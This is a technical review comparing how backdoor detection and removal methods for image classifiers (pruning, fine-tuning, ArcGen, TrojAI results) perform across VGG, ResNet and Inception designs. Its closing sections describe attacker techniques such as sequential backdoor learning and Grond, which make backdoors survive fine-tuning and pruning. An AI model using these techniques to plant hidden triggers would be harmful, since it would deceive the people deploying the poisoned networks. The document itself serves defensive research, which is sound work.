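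These differences make the method less reliable, but they don't explain why it still worked on ResNet-18 and failed on VGG-16. ResNet-18's features may separate the trigger more clearly, or its clean classes may be more evenly spread. Scoring each class separately on both networks would help distinguish these explanations. Design again doesn't fully explain the results, since the AUROC for Blended was 96.2% on ResNet-18 but 41.3% on PreAct-ResNet-101.

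### Why a detector trained on one design can fail on another

A defender who has only the finished network can search for a small pattern that makes the network assign many images to one class, as Neural Cleanse does. The natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in clean networks can cause false alarms in this search. Another approach is to train many clean and backdoored networks, then train a detector to tell them apart.

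VGG-16 has about 20 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, arranged in different layers, so a detector that takes the weights of one as input cannot directly process the other. A detector that uses the networks' outputs avoids this problem. The defender feeds the same set of images, called queries, to every network and gives the detector the resulting class probabilities.

Even clean networks respond differently to the same queries if their designs differ. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *ARCGEN* that the outputs of different designs formed separate clusters, even when the networks had learned the same task. A detector trained on one cluster therefore can't reliably distinguish clean from backdoored networks in another.

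### ArcGen

Yang and colleagues' method, ArcGen, tries to remove the traces of a network's design before deciding whether it has a backdoor. It passes the outputs through two additional fully connected layers, the alignment layers, and trains these layers and the queries together. Besides the usual objective of telling clean and backdoored networks apart, the training has two others:

- A separate classifier tries to identify the network's design from the aligned features, and the alignment layers learn to make this impossible.
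- Networks of different designs with the same trigger and target class should produce similar features.

ArcGen also sets some of the training networks' weights to zero at random, to imitate a wider range of designs.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the detector on 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks of each of three designs: a simple convolutional network, ResNet18 and SENet18, a ResNet variant that adjusts the strength of each channel. They then tested it on new networks of these designs and of three unseen designs, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are compact networks for devices with little computing power. The table gives AUROCs on BadNets for ArcGen and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), an earlier detector that also uses queries. Here each score belongs to a whole network instead of an image.

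| Design | Seen in training | GTSRB: MNTD | GTSRB: ArcGen | CIFAR-10: MNTD | CIFAR-10: ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Yes | 96.8% | 99.4% | 68.5% | 92.0% |
| SENet18 | Yes | 86.8% | 96.0% | 68.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 88.6% | 97.6% | 70.6% | 94.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 56.8% | 94.4% | 57.7% | 85.1% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 51.7% | 84.0% | 58.4% | 87.8% |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 51.7% | 61.8% | 51.7% | 74.5% |

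On unseen designs, ArcGen's average gain over MNTD was about 23 percentage points across the BadNets and Blended attacks on three datasets. The largest gain was 42.5 points, for MobileNetV2 on GTSRB with the Blended attack. ArcGen still did little better than guessing on EfficientNetB0 with GTSRB.

ArcGen's two alignment objectives account for much of its improvement. Without them, its AUROC for MobileNetV2 on GTSRB fell from 94.4% to 59.1%, close to MNTD's result. ArcGen still did better on a design when it had been trained on that design. Its AUROC on ResNet18 was 97.6% when the training set included ResNet18, but 80.6% when the set contained only the simple network and SENet18.

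Yang and colleagues did not test a VGG or an Inception network. Their closest substitute for VGG is a simple chain of four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers. When they trained detectors on ResNet18, SENet18 and MobileNetV2 and left out this simple network, ArcGen reached an AUROC of 89.5% on it, compared with 53.2% for MNTD. This suggests that ArcGen can transfer from networks with shortcut connections to one without them, although a VGG is much deeper than the simple network.

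*Odyssey* (2020) provides 3,460 clean and backdoored networks, including VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet models trained on CIFAR-10. They could be used to test backdoor detection across all three families.

### Results by design in TrojAI

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the TrojAI programme to develop detectors for backdoored networks. NIST, the US standards institute, tested competing teams' detectors on unseen networks in rounds that were each meant to be harder than the last, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes.

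The first round contained 1,000 ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, half of them backdoored. The networks classified artificial traffic signs into five classes, and the triggers were polygons placed on the signs. *Cassandra* (2020) reports attack success rates above 99.8% for the Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks in this round, so weak backdoors cannot explain detection failures on those two designs.

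Bajcsy and Majurski (2021) report detection results for each design in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*. They altered or removed different groups of convolutional filters, measured each altered network's accuracy on clean images, and used these accuracies to predict whether the original network had a backdoor. Guessing would give an error of 50% on this task.

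| Design | Networks | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 395 | 27.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 319 | 30.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 286 | 32.9% |

The ranking is weak evidence about how design affects detection. With the number of networks tested, the five-point gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The figures are also the best of 31 configurations, so all three are better than a defender could expect in practice.

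The second round had 1,104 networks and 22 designs. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes this round as harder because it had up to 25 classes, added photo filters as triggers and included attacks on only one or two classes. Yet Bajcsy and Majurski's average error fell to 17.6%. Some of the improvement could be due to overfitting, because they chose the best settings for each design separately, and for nearly all designs their formula had 16 adjustable coefficients for only about 50 networks. The eight designs that met NIST's accuracy target included Inception-v3, ResNet18, ResNet101 and VGG-13, so the method succeeded in more than one family.

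### Links between shallow and deep layers

A backdoor might also change which neurons respond together. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the correlation ρ between the responses of every pair of neurons and defined the distance between the two as 1 − ρ. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore 0.05 apart, even if they are in distant layers with no direct connection.

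The method gradually raises a distance threshold and links every pair of neurons whose distance is below it. Some links form loops, which disappear at higher thresholds when more links fill them in. A loop that appears at 0.2 and disappears at 0.6 has a persistence of 0.4. The detector uses 12 such measurements to classify a network as clean or backdoored.

Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet18 networks trained on handwritten digits. In the backdoored networks, the most persistent loops often included a link between a shallow and a deep layer. They suggest that shallow neurons detect the trigger and deep ones respond by changing the prediction. The links, which they call "short cuts", are correlations rather than ResNet's shortcut connections. Only about ten of the 70 backdoored networks had markedly long links in their most persistent loops, so the pattern is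 far from universal even in ResNet18.

Zheng and colleagues did not measure the length of these links in networks without shortcut connections. Their detector did work on LeNet5, a small digit classifier that has none, with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 97% on ResNet18 for the same digits. They also built two tiny networks without shortcut connections, one clean and one backdoored, and proved that their loops differ, so a backdoor can change the pattern of correlations even in such a network. But LeNet5 has too few layers to test whether links between distant layers are typical of backdoors, and the detector's other measurements could explain its success there.

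Results from the first TrojAI round also varied by design. The topological detector had an AUROC of 87% on ResNet-50 and 69% on DenseNet-121, although DenseNet has even more connections that skip layers. Zheng and colleagues left out the round's Inception-v3 networks. To test whether the long links depend on shortcut connections, researchers could train VGG-19 and ResNet18, with and without its shortcuts, on the same poisoned images and measure the links in each.

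## Removing a backdoor: pruning and fine-tuning on different designs

A defender who suspects a backdoor can discard the network or try to repair it. For a repair, the defender usually starts with the trained network and a small set of clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. Pruning removes channels that seem to serve the backdoor, while fine-tuning trains the weights further. The network's design affects how removing a channel changes the rest of the network, and some pruning methods work only on networks with batch normalisation.

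### What removing one channel does

Suppose that a trigger raises the value of one channel by 10 (an illustrative number, not a measurement), and a defender prunes a filter that produces this channel. The effect of pruning depends on how the network's layers are connected.

In VGG, the next layer receives only the output of the current one, so setting the channel to zero removes the whole increase of 10. The trigger's signal still reaches the next layer only if other channels in the same layer also carry it.

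In a ResNet, a block's layers and its shortcut both contribute to the same channel. If the shortcut supplies 6 and the block's second convolution adds 4, pruning the filter in that convolution leaves the 6. To remove the channel's signal, the defender has to prune every layer that adds to it, or set the channel to zero after the addition. In the later stages of ResNet-18, three layers contribute to each channel: the second convolution of each of the two blocks, and the projection. No shortcut adds to the output of a block's first convolution, so pruning a filter there removes that feature completely, but only from what that block adds to its shortcut.

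In an Inception module, pruning a filter at the end of one branch affects only that branch's part of the output. Suppose that in GoogLeNet's module 3a the trigger raises one of the 5×5 branch's 32 output channels and one channel in the 3×3 branch. Pruning the first channel leaves the second unchanged, so the next module still receives the second channel's increase. Pruning one of the 16 reduced channels at the start of the 5×5 branch, however, can change all 32 of that branch's outputs.

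This reasoning suggests that pruning a channel removes its signal most completely in VGG, whether that signal represents ordinary features or the trigger. It doesn't show which design is easiest to repair, because any network can spread a trigger's signal over many channels. Veit and colleagues reduced a VGG to chance accuracy by deleting whole layers, not single channels.

### Pruning dormant channels

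*Fine-Pruning* (2018) starts from the observation that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay almost inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, averages each channel's activity in the last convolutional layer, and removes channels one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on held-out clean images falls below a chosen limit, then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy.

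Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network, from 77% to 13% in a speech network and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign network. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. Removing those neurons makes ordinary predictions less accurate, so the defence has to rely on fine-tuning.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor with a similar advantage. This backdoor stays dormant until the network unlearns certain training images. Once active, it kept a high ASR across a wide range of pruning levels. The ASR fell clearly only when the defender removed so many neurons that clean accuracy also dropped substantially.

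Pruning the last convolutional layer is more complicated in ResNet. In ResNet-18, a shortcut is added to that layer's output before it reaches the classifier, so removing a filter does not by itself set the channel to zero. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that most pruning methods multiply a layer's output by a mask instead of editing its weights. In a ResNet, the mask's effect depends on whether it is applied before or after the shortcut is added.

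### Finding suspicious channels from statistics and weights

Batch-normalisation-based pruning (BNP) uses the statistics that a network stores during training. If the training data contained triggered images, each channel's stored mean and standard deviation include its responses to them. The defender measures both statistics again on clean images and looks for channels where they differ from the stored values.

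Suppose that a channel's values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 10 with the same spread on triggered ones. With a poisoning rate of 10%, the stored mean is 1 and the stored standard deviation is about 3.2. BNP measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is about 3.8 here but 0.16 with a poisoning rate of 1%, so the channel would be much harder to find at the lower rate.

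BNP prunes the channels in each layer whose divergence exceeds

threshold = layer average + λ × layer standard deviation.

The method assumes that the channels carrying the backdoor stand out in this way. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that BNP's original paper demonstrates the mismatch for only one filter.

CLP, or channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, needs no images. A Lipschitz constant limits how much an output can change for a given change in the input. CLP estimates this limit for each filter by arranging its weights in a matrix and calculating the largest singular value, which measures how much the matrix can amplify an input. It then prunes the filters with unusually high values, using the same kind of threshold as BNP. The reasoning is that a small trigger needs strong amplification to change a prediction.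 The measure correlates with how much the trigger changes each channel, but most filters respond to the trigger to some extent, so there is no clean division between backdoor filters and ordinary ones.

### Weight perturbation and batch normalisation

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for channels that are sensitive to changes in their weights. It searches for small proportional changes that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored network, such changes cause more errors than in a clean one, and the errors tend towards the attacker's target class. ANP then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each channel, minimising

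λ × error with the mask + (1 − λ) × worst error with the mask and perturbed weights.

The search for harmful changes alternates with adjustments to the mask. Finally, the defender prunes the channels with the lowest mask values.

Batch normalisation can cancel these perturbations, as *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) explains. If every output z of a filter increases by a factor c, its mean μ and standard deviation σ increase by the same factor. When the layer normalises with these new statistics, the result is

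γ × (cz − cμ)/(cσ) + β = γ × (z − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are the layer's learned scale and shift. The factor disappears, and the perturbation has no effect. ANP therefore perturbs and masks the batch normalisation layer instead of the filter.

Because of this adaptation, the usual version of ANP needs batch normalisation, although the basic idea would also work without it. Wu and colleagues list ANP, BNP and a related method called EP as needing batch normalisation layers, which the original VGG and GoogLeNet don't have.

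Two studies that report results for "VGG19" can therefore differ in which defences they could test. Wu and colleagues' benchmark uses VGG19-BN, on which all three methods run. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, used a VGG19 without batch normalisation and could not apply ANP or EP to it.

VGG is well suited to testing the effect of batch normalisation itself, because it was developed independently of the technique and pretrained versions exist with and without it. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) used VGG for these reasons. Researchers could poison both versions in the same way and compare how well methods such as Fine-Pruning, which works on either, remove the backdoor.

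### Fine-tuning and flat minima

Ordinary fine-tuning can fail because a backdoored network already classifies clean images well. Wu and colleagues studied this for the label-consistent attack on PreAct-ResNet18. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at a 10% rate. Fine-tuning changed the network's responses to triggered images much more at the 10% rate. They suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights little when a network makes few errors on clean images, so the backdoor can survive.

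*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu et al.) introduces FT-SAM, a more disruptive form of fine-tuning. At each step, FT-SAM finds a small change to the weights that increases the error on clean images, then updates the original weights to reduce the error measured with that change applied. Training therefore moves towards a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. The method allows larger changes to larger weights because channels that respond strongly to the trigger tend to have large weights.

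Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), from Wei and colleagues, alters images instead of weights. It keeps the backdoored network for reference and repairs a copy:

1. For each clean image, find a small change that makes both networks give the same wrong answer.
2. Train the copy to classify the clean image correctly and to stop giving that wrong answer on the altered one.
3. Repeat with new changes as the copy improves.

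The altered images stand in for the unknown trigger. If a triggered image still fools the repaired copy, both networks assign it to the target class, so it is also one of their shared errors. Wei and colleagues prove that removing these errors limits how well the backdoor still works, as long as the trigger is no larger than the changes the search allows.

The table gives attack success rates for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10% and clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

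| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 57.1% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 6.1% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 0.04% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

SAU reduced clean accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for BadNets and 2.5 for Blended. It failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the warping changed the most affected pixel in each image by an average of 0.35, but SAU searched only for changes of up to 0.2. SAU worked on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.17. Both tests used the same network, so its architecture does not explain the failure.

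The six methods have different requirements:

| Method | What it changes | Sign of a backdoor | Clean images | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Removes channels, then fine-tunes | Low activity on clean images | Needed | Not needed |
| BNP | Removes channels | Stored statistics that differ from clean ones | Needed | Needed |
| CLP | Removes channels | Strong amplification | Not needed | Not needed in principle |
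| ANP | Removes channels | Sensitivity to changed weights | Needed | Needed in the usual version |
| FT-SAM | Adjusts weights | None; it disrupts large weights most | Needed | Not needed |
| SAU | Adjusts weights | Errors shared with the original network | Needed | Not needed |

### Sixteen methods on four designs

The 2024 evaluation by Dunnett and colleagues is the broadest test of removal methods across designs. They used VGG-19 with batch normalisation, PreAct-ResNet18, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large, but no Inception network. EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large are compact designs that also contain residual connections.

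They combined these networks with eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which gave 288 attack scenarios. They then applied 16 removal methods with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and repeated each test with ten random selections of images. In total, they ran 122,236 experiments.

Besides the ASR, they measured two kinds of damage. The accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) is the share of clean accuracy lost in the repair. The recovery difference ratio (RDR) is the gap between the original clean accuracy and the repaired network's accuracy on triggered images, as a share of the original clean accuracy. For example, if a repair lowers a network's clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, and the repaired network correctly classifies 63% of triggered images, the ARR is 10% and the RDR is 30%. A repair can reduce the ASR to zero and still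 have a high RDR if the network now assigns triggered images to other wrong classes.

No newer pruning method had a better median result than Fine-Pruning, which was six years old. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and both lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Most methods also left the backdoor strong in a long tail of scenarios, so a good median gives a defender limited assurance about a particular network.

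### Differences between VGG and ResNet

Most methods gave inconsistent results across the four designs. SAU varied least. Dunnett and colleagues plot VGG and ResNet separately, but they report no figures for either and describe no difference between the two. The largest shifts they describe involve the compact designs:

- CLP reduced clean accuracy much more on EfficientNet than on the other networks.
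- ANP and NPD, a method that adds a small filtering layer, left a higher ASR on MobileNet.
- BNP's effect on clean accuracy was fairly stable, but its ASR and its recovery of triggered images varied with the design.
- FT-SAM had similar medians on all four networks, but its worst cases differed. Where it damaged clean accuracy less often, the backdoor tended to survive more often.

Some of these shifts may occur because many filters in the compact networks take input from only one channel, whereas filters in VGG-19 and ResNet-18 combine all the channels of the previous layer. A test for unusual filters or sensitive channels could therefore work differently on the compact networks, even though they have residual connections like ResNet.

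The choice of settings is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues found that ANP, CLP and EP depend strongly on how aggressively they prune. Dunnett and colleagues used one threshold for CLP and one set of values for ANP throughout, and the original tests of ANP used ResNet-18. A method could do worse on another design because its settings don't suit that design. A defender can't easily correct this, because tuning the settings to lower the ASR would require images with the attacker's trigger.

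Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the amount of clean data, the attack and the dataset affected the results more than the other factors they varied, including the network's design. Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove. Removal also tended to get harder as the number of classes grew, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB to Tiny ImageNet. The poisoning rate mattered less, except that FT-SAM left a much higher ASR when few images were poisoned.

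### Pruning with an invertible mask

Dunnett and colleagues later proposed invertible masking using selection (IMS), a pruning method that works on both VGG and ResNet. An ordinary mask removes suspected backdoor channels. IMS also tests the opposite mask, which removes channels needed for clean images and keeps the suspected ones. If the suspected channels carry the backdoor, the network with the opposite mask should fail on clean images but still respond to the trigger.

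Most channels serve both purposes, so IMS learns which ones to leave alone. Each channel has a mask value a and a selection value s, both between 0 and 1. The two masks are

mask = σ(20(a − 0.5)) + s × σ(20(0.5 − a))

opposite mask = σ(20(0.5 − a)) + s × σ(20(a − 0.5)),

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. For a channel with a = 0.2 and s = 0, the mask is about 0.002 and the opposite mask about 0.998, so the first removes the channel and the second keeps it. If s is 1, both masks equal 1 and neither removes it.

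Since the trigger is unknown, IMS searches for changes to clean images that fool both the full network and the network with the opposite mask. It then adjusts the ordinary mask until these changes no longer work. The table gives medians over the same 288 scenarios, so each figure combines all four designs.

| Clean images per class | Measure | Fine-Pruning | ANP | IMS | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
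| 2 | ASR | 29.5% | 51.4% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| | ARR | 3.2% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| | RDR | 66.5% | 65.8% | 38.9% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 10 | ASR | 6.0% | 25.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| | ARR | 6.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| | RDR | 56.1% | 58.5% | 28.5% | 33.7% | 42.1% |
| 100 | ASR | 12.4% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| | ARR | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| | RDR | 36.7% | 56.9% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 37.1% |

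The amount of clean data made a large difference. With two images per class (only 20 in total on CIFAR-10), the network lost 19% of its clean accuracy in the median case after FT-SAM, but with 100 per class it lost almost none. IMS was best at restoring the correct classification of triggered images when clean data was scarce, and FT-SAM was best when there was more.

Dunnett and colleagues also report how many channels in each network IMS selected for possible removal, by either mask, so VGG and ResNet can be compared directly. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the share of channels selected and the loss of clean accuracy.

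| Dataset | Selected in VGG-19 | Selected in ResNet18 | Correlation, VGG-19 | Correlation, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1–12.5% | 1.7–13.0% | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| GTSRB | 2.3–10.7% | 2.6–9.9% | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.7–13.0% | 2.6–11.1% | 0.68 | 0.58 |

IMS selected similar shares of channels in the two designs, even though only ResNet has shortcuts that can feed values into a pruned channel. In EfficientNet and MobileNet, the share never exceeded 6%.

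On GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, selecting more channels was correlated with a greater loss of accuracy, more strongly in VGG than in ResNet. This is consistent with shortcuts protecting ResNet's ordinary features, but the evidence is weak. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as more channels are selected, not how much it falls. MobileNet also had the strongest correlation on Tiny ImageNet (0.93), even though it has residual connections.

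Other recent work gives less information about network design. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares its method with eight others, including Fine-Pruning, CLP, ANP, FT-SAM and SAU, but mainly on ResNet-18. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) examines how researchers measure the performance of repaired networks on clean images. Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, because two networks that are each 90% accurate can misclassify different images.

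### Backdoors trained to resist fine-tuning

An attacker who controls training can prepare a backdoor for the defences it will face. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called sequential backdoor learning (SBL). The attacker first trains the network on poisoned data while steering it towards a flat minimum, then fine-tunes it on clean images at a low learning rate, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to the backdoor. The second step imitates a defender's fine-tuning, so the network has already learned to keep its backdoor through such training.

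Pham and colleagues tested SBL at a 10% poisoning rate on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-18. Each cell in the table gives the ASR after FT-SAM, first for an ordinary backdoor and then for one trained with SBL. SIG adds faint wave-like stripes to the image.

| Dataset | Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 2.5% / 100% | 12.2% / 98.9% | 1.3% / 100% |
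| | Blended | 33.1% / 100% | 40.0% / 96.1% | 11.7% / 100% |
| | SIG | 0.5% / 99.3% | 1.2% / 88.9% | 1.4% / 100% |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.2% / 100% | 0.1% / 100% | 4.6% / 100% |
| | Blended | 7.1% / 100% | 85.9% / 99.9% | 21.3% / 100% |
| | SIG | 1.3% / 100% | 40.5% / 100% | 64.2% / 100% |

SBL made the backdoor resistant to removal on all three networks. The results for ordinary backdoors are more informative about design, and they show no consistent advantage for VGG or ResNet. FT-SAM removed Blended more effectively from VGG-16 than from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but less effectively on GTSRB. For Blended on GTSRB, the two ResNets differed by 79 percentage points, far more than ResNet-18 and VGG-16 did.

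SBL had to steer the model towards a flat minimum to withstand FT-SAM. When Pham and colleagues left this step out on ResNet-18 with BadNets and CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 6.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 40.5%. They tested SBL only against defences based on fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether pruning or SAU would remove these backdoors.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tests backdoor attacks against defences that include pruning and fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, every existing attack it tested failed against at least one defence that examines or changes a network's weights, and the fine-tuning defence FT-SAM weakened all of them. The paper's own attack, Grond, is designed to evade such defences and did better than the others. Backdoors built into a network's architecture rather than its weights can survive even complete retraining.

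A low ASR after repair also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In the IMS paper, Dunnett and colleagues tested an attacker who can query the repaired network without limit and adjust the triggered images until they work again. On ResNet with GTSRB, this raised the ASR of BadNets to 61% after IMS and 58% after FT-SAM, but only to 0.4% after SAU. For SSBA, the rates were 98%, 84% and 71%. Some of this success may come from ordinary adversarial changes that would fool any network. Running the same attack on a ResNet and a VGG that never had a backdoor would show how much of it does.
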